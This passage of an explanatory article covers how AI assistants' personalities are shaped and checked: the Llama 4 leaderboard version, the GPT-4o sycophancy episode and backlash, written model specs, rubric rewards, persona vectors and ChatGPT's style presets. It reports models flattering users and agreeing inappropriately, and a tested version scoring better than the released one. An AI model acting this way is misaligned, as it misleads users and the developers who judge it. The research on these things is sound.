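After complaints, the platform published more than 2,000 contests involving the tested version of Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. The public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who chose Llama 4 because of the advertised score would have got an assistant that voters liked much less. But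 the two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't tell from the drop how many votes were due to style alone.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI had the opposite problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes. Its writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers.

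Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. He also wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. Futurism reports that he promised to give GPT-5 a warmer personality that would be less annoying than GPT-4o's.

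People who protest online aren't a representative sample, but the protest shows that users can pressure a developer to restore a personality it has reason to change. The April update had been a more extreme version of the same model.

OpenAI responded in part by offering more choice, adding Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities in November 2025, as The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT* reports. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that turning warmth down should make the tone more neutral but leave the answer just as long and complete.

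### Writing down a character

Developers also decide the manner they want before they collect any ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both public, describe how their assistants should behave. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", while Anthropic wants Claude to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. Both companies also set limits on kindness. OpenAI says its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 rules out even white lies.

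A document describing how a model should behave has no effect until a developer builds it into training or instructions. OpenAI lists agreement with its Model Spec as one of several reward signals, alongside correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A model can therefore depart from the Model Spec if another signal gets too much weight, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o.

Developers can also have another AI model score responses against written criteria, but the criteria can themselves introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and compared it with one trained on criteria that played them down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect.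 Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from separate written criteria, so developers can see how much each one counts and prevent an undesirable behaviour such as flattery from ever adding to the score. A reward model trained directly on people's choices doesn't give them this control, because the choices don't come with reasons.

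### Examples, instructions and internal directions

The simplest way to train a particular style is to have the model imitate examples of it. In the Oxford experiment, fewer than 4,000 rewritten replies were enough to make five models warmer. Adding an instruction to the system prompt is quicker because it needs no training. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday after the April update to reduce the harm, whereas restoring the old model took about another day. TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* quotes a system prompt instruction in its headline and attributes it to OpenAI.

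Researchers can also change a model's manner by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which uses what are called persona vectors. A program starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't. At each step of writing, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The persona vector is the difference between the average lists for the two groups:

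v = average(with the trait) − average(without the trait)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's numbers as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Fein and colleagues removed the bias against hedges with a closely related calculation.

Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model, and may notice its activity shifting towards sycophancy before users complain. Other researchers have built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them to set several traits at once. However, a vector captures whatever separates its two groups of examples. If the sycophantic examples also happened to be friendlier, subtracting the vector would remove some friendliness too.

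### Does a new tone leave the answer alone?

ChatGPT users can now choose between a default style and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says the choice affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do. It describes Friendly as warm and chatty, and Candid as bluntly honest and encouraging.

OpenAI's sample answers suggest that tone and content are harder to separate. They include three answers to whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket: "not really" (Candid), "Possible but limited" (Efficient) and "You could try" (Friendly). Among the answers to whether ants farm fungi, only the Quirky one mistakenly dates the practice to when dinosaurs were still around. Research dates it to about 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, or later. A few samples can't show that one style is less accurate in general, but a playful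 style encourages embellishment.

A proper test would ask every personality the same questions and count the errors, but OpenAI's description gives no such figures. The nearest published test is the Oxford experiment, where training models to be warmer added errors without lowering most models' scores on standard tests of ability. So even if OpenAI is right that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do, some personalities could still give users worse answers. The effect may be smaller than in that experiment, since choosing a style from a menu is probably closer to instructing a model than to retraining it.

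What an assistant knows about its user can also affect how readily it agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages containing doubtful claims, with or without a profile of the person making them. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A long, impersonal text in the same conversation slightly reduced it, so the extra length wasn't the cause. OpenAI's review also reports that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it found no evidence of a general effect. Two people who choose the same personality may therefore get different amounts of agreement, depending on what the assistant has stored about them.
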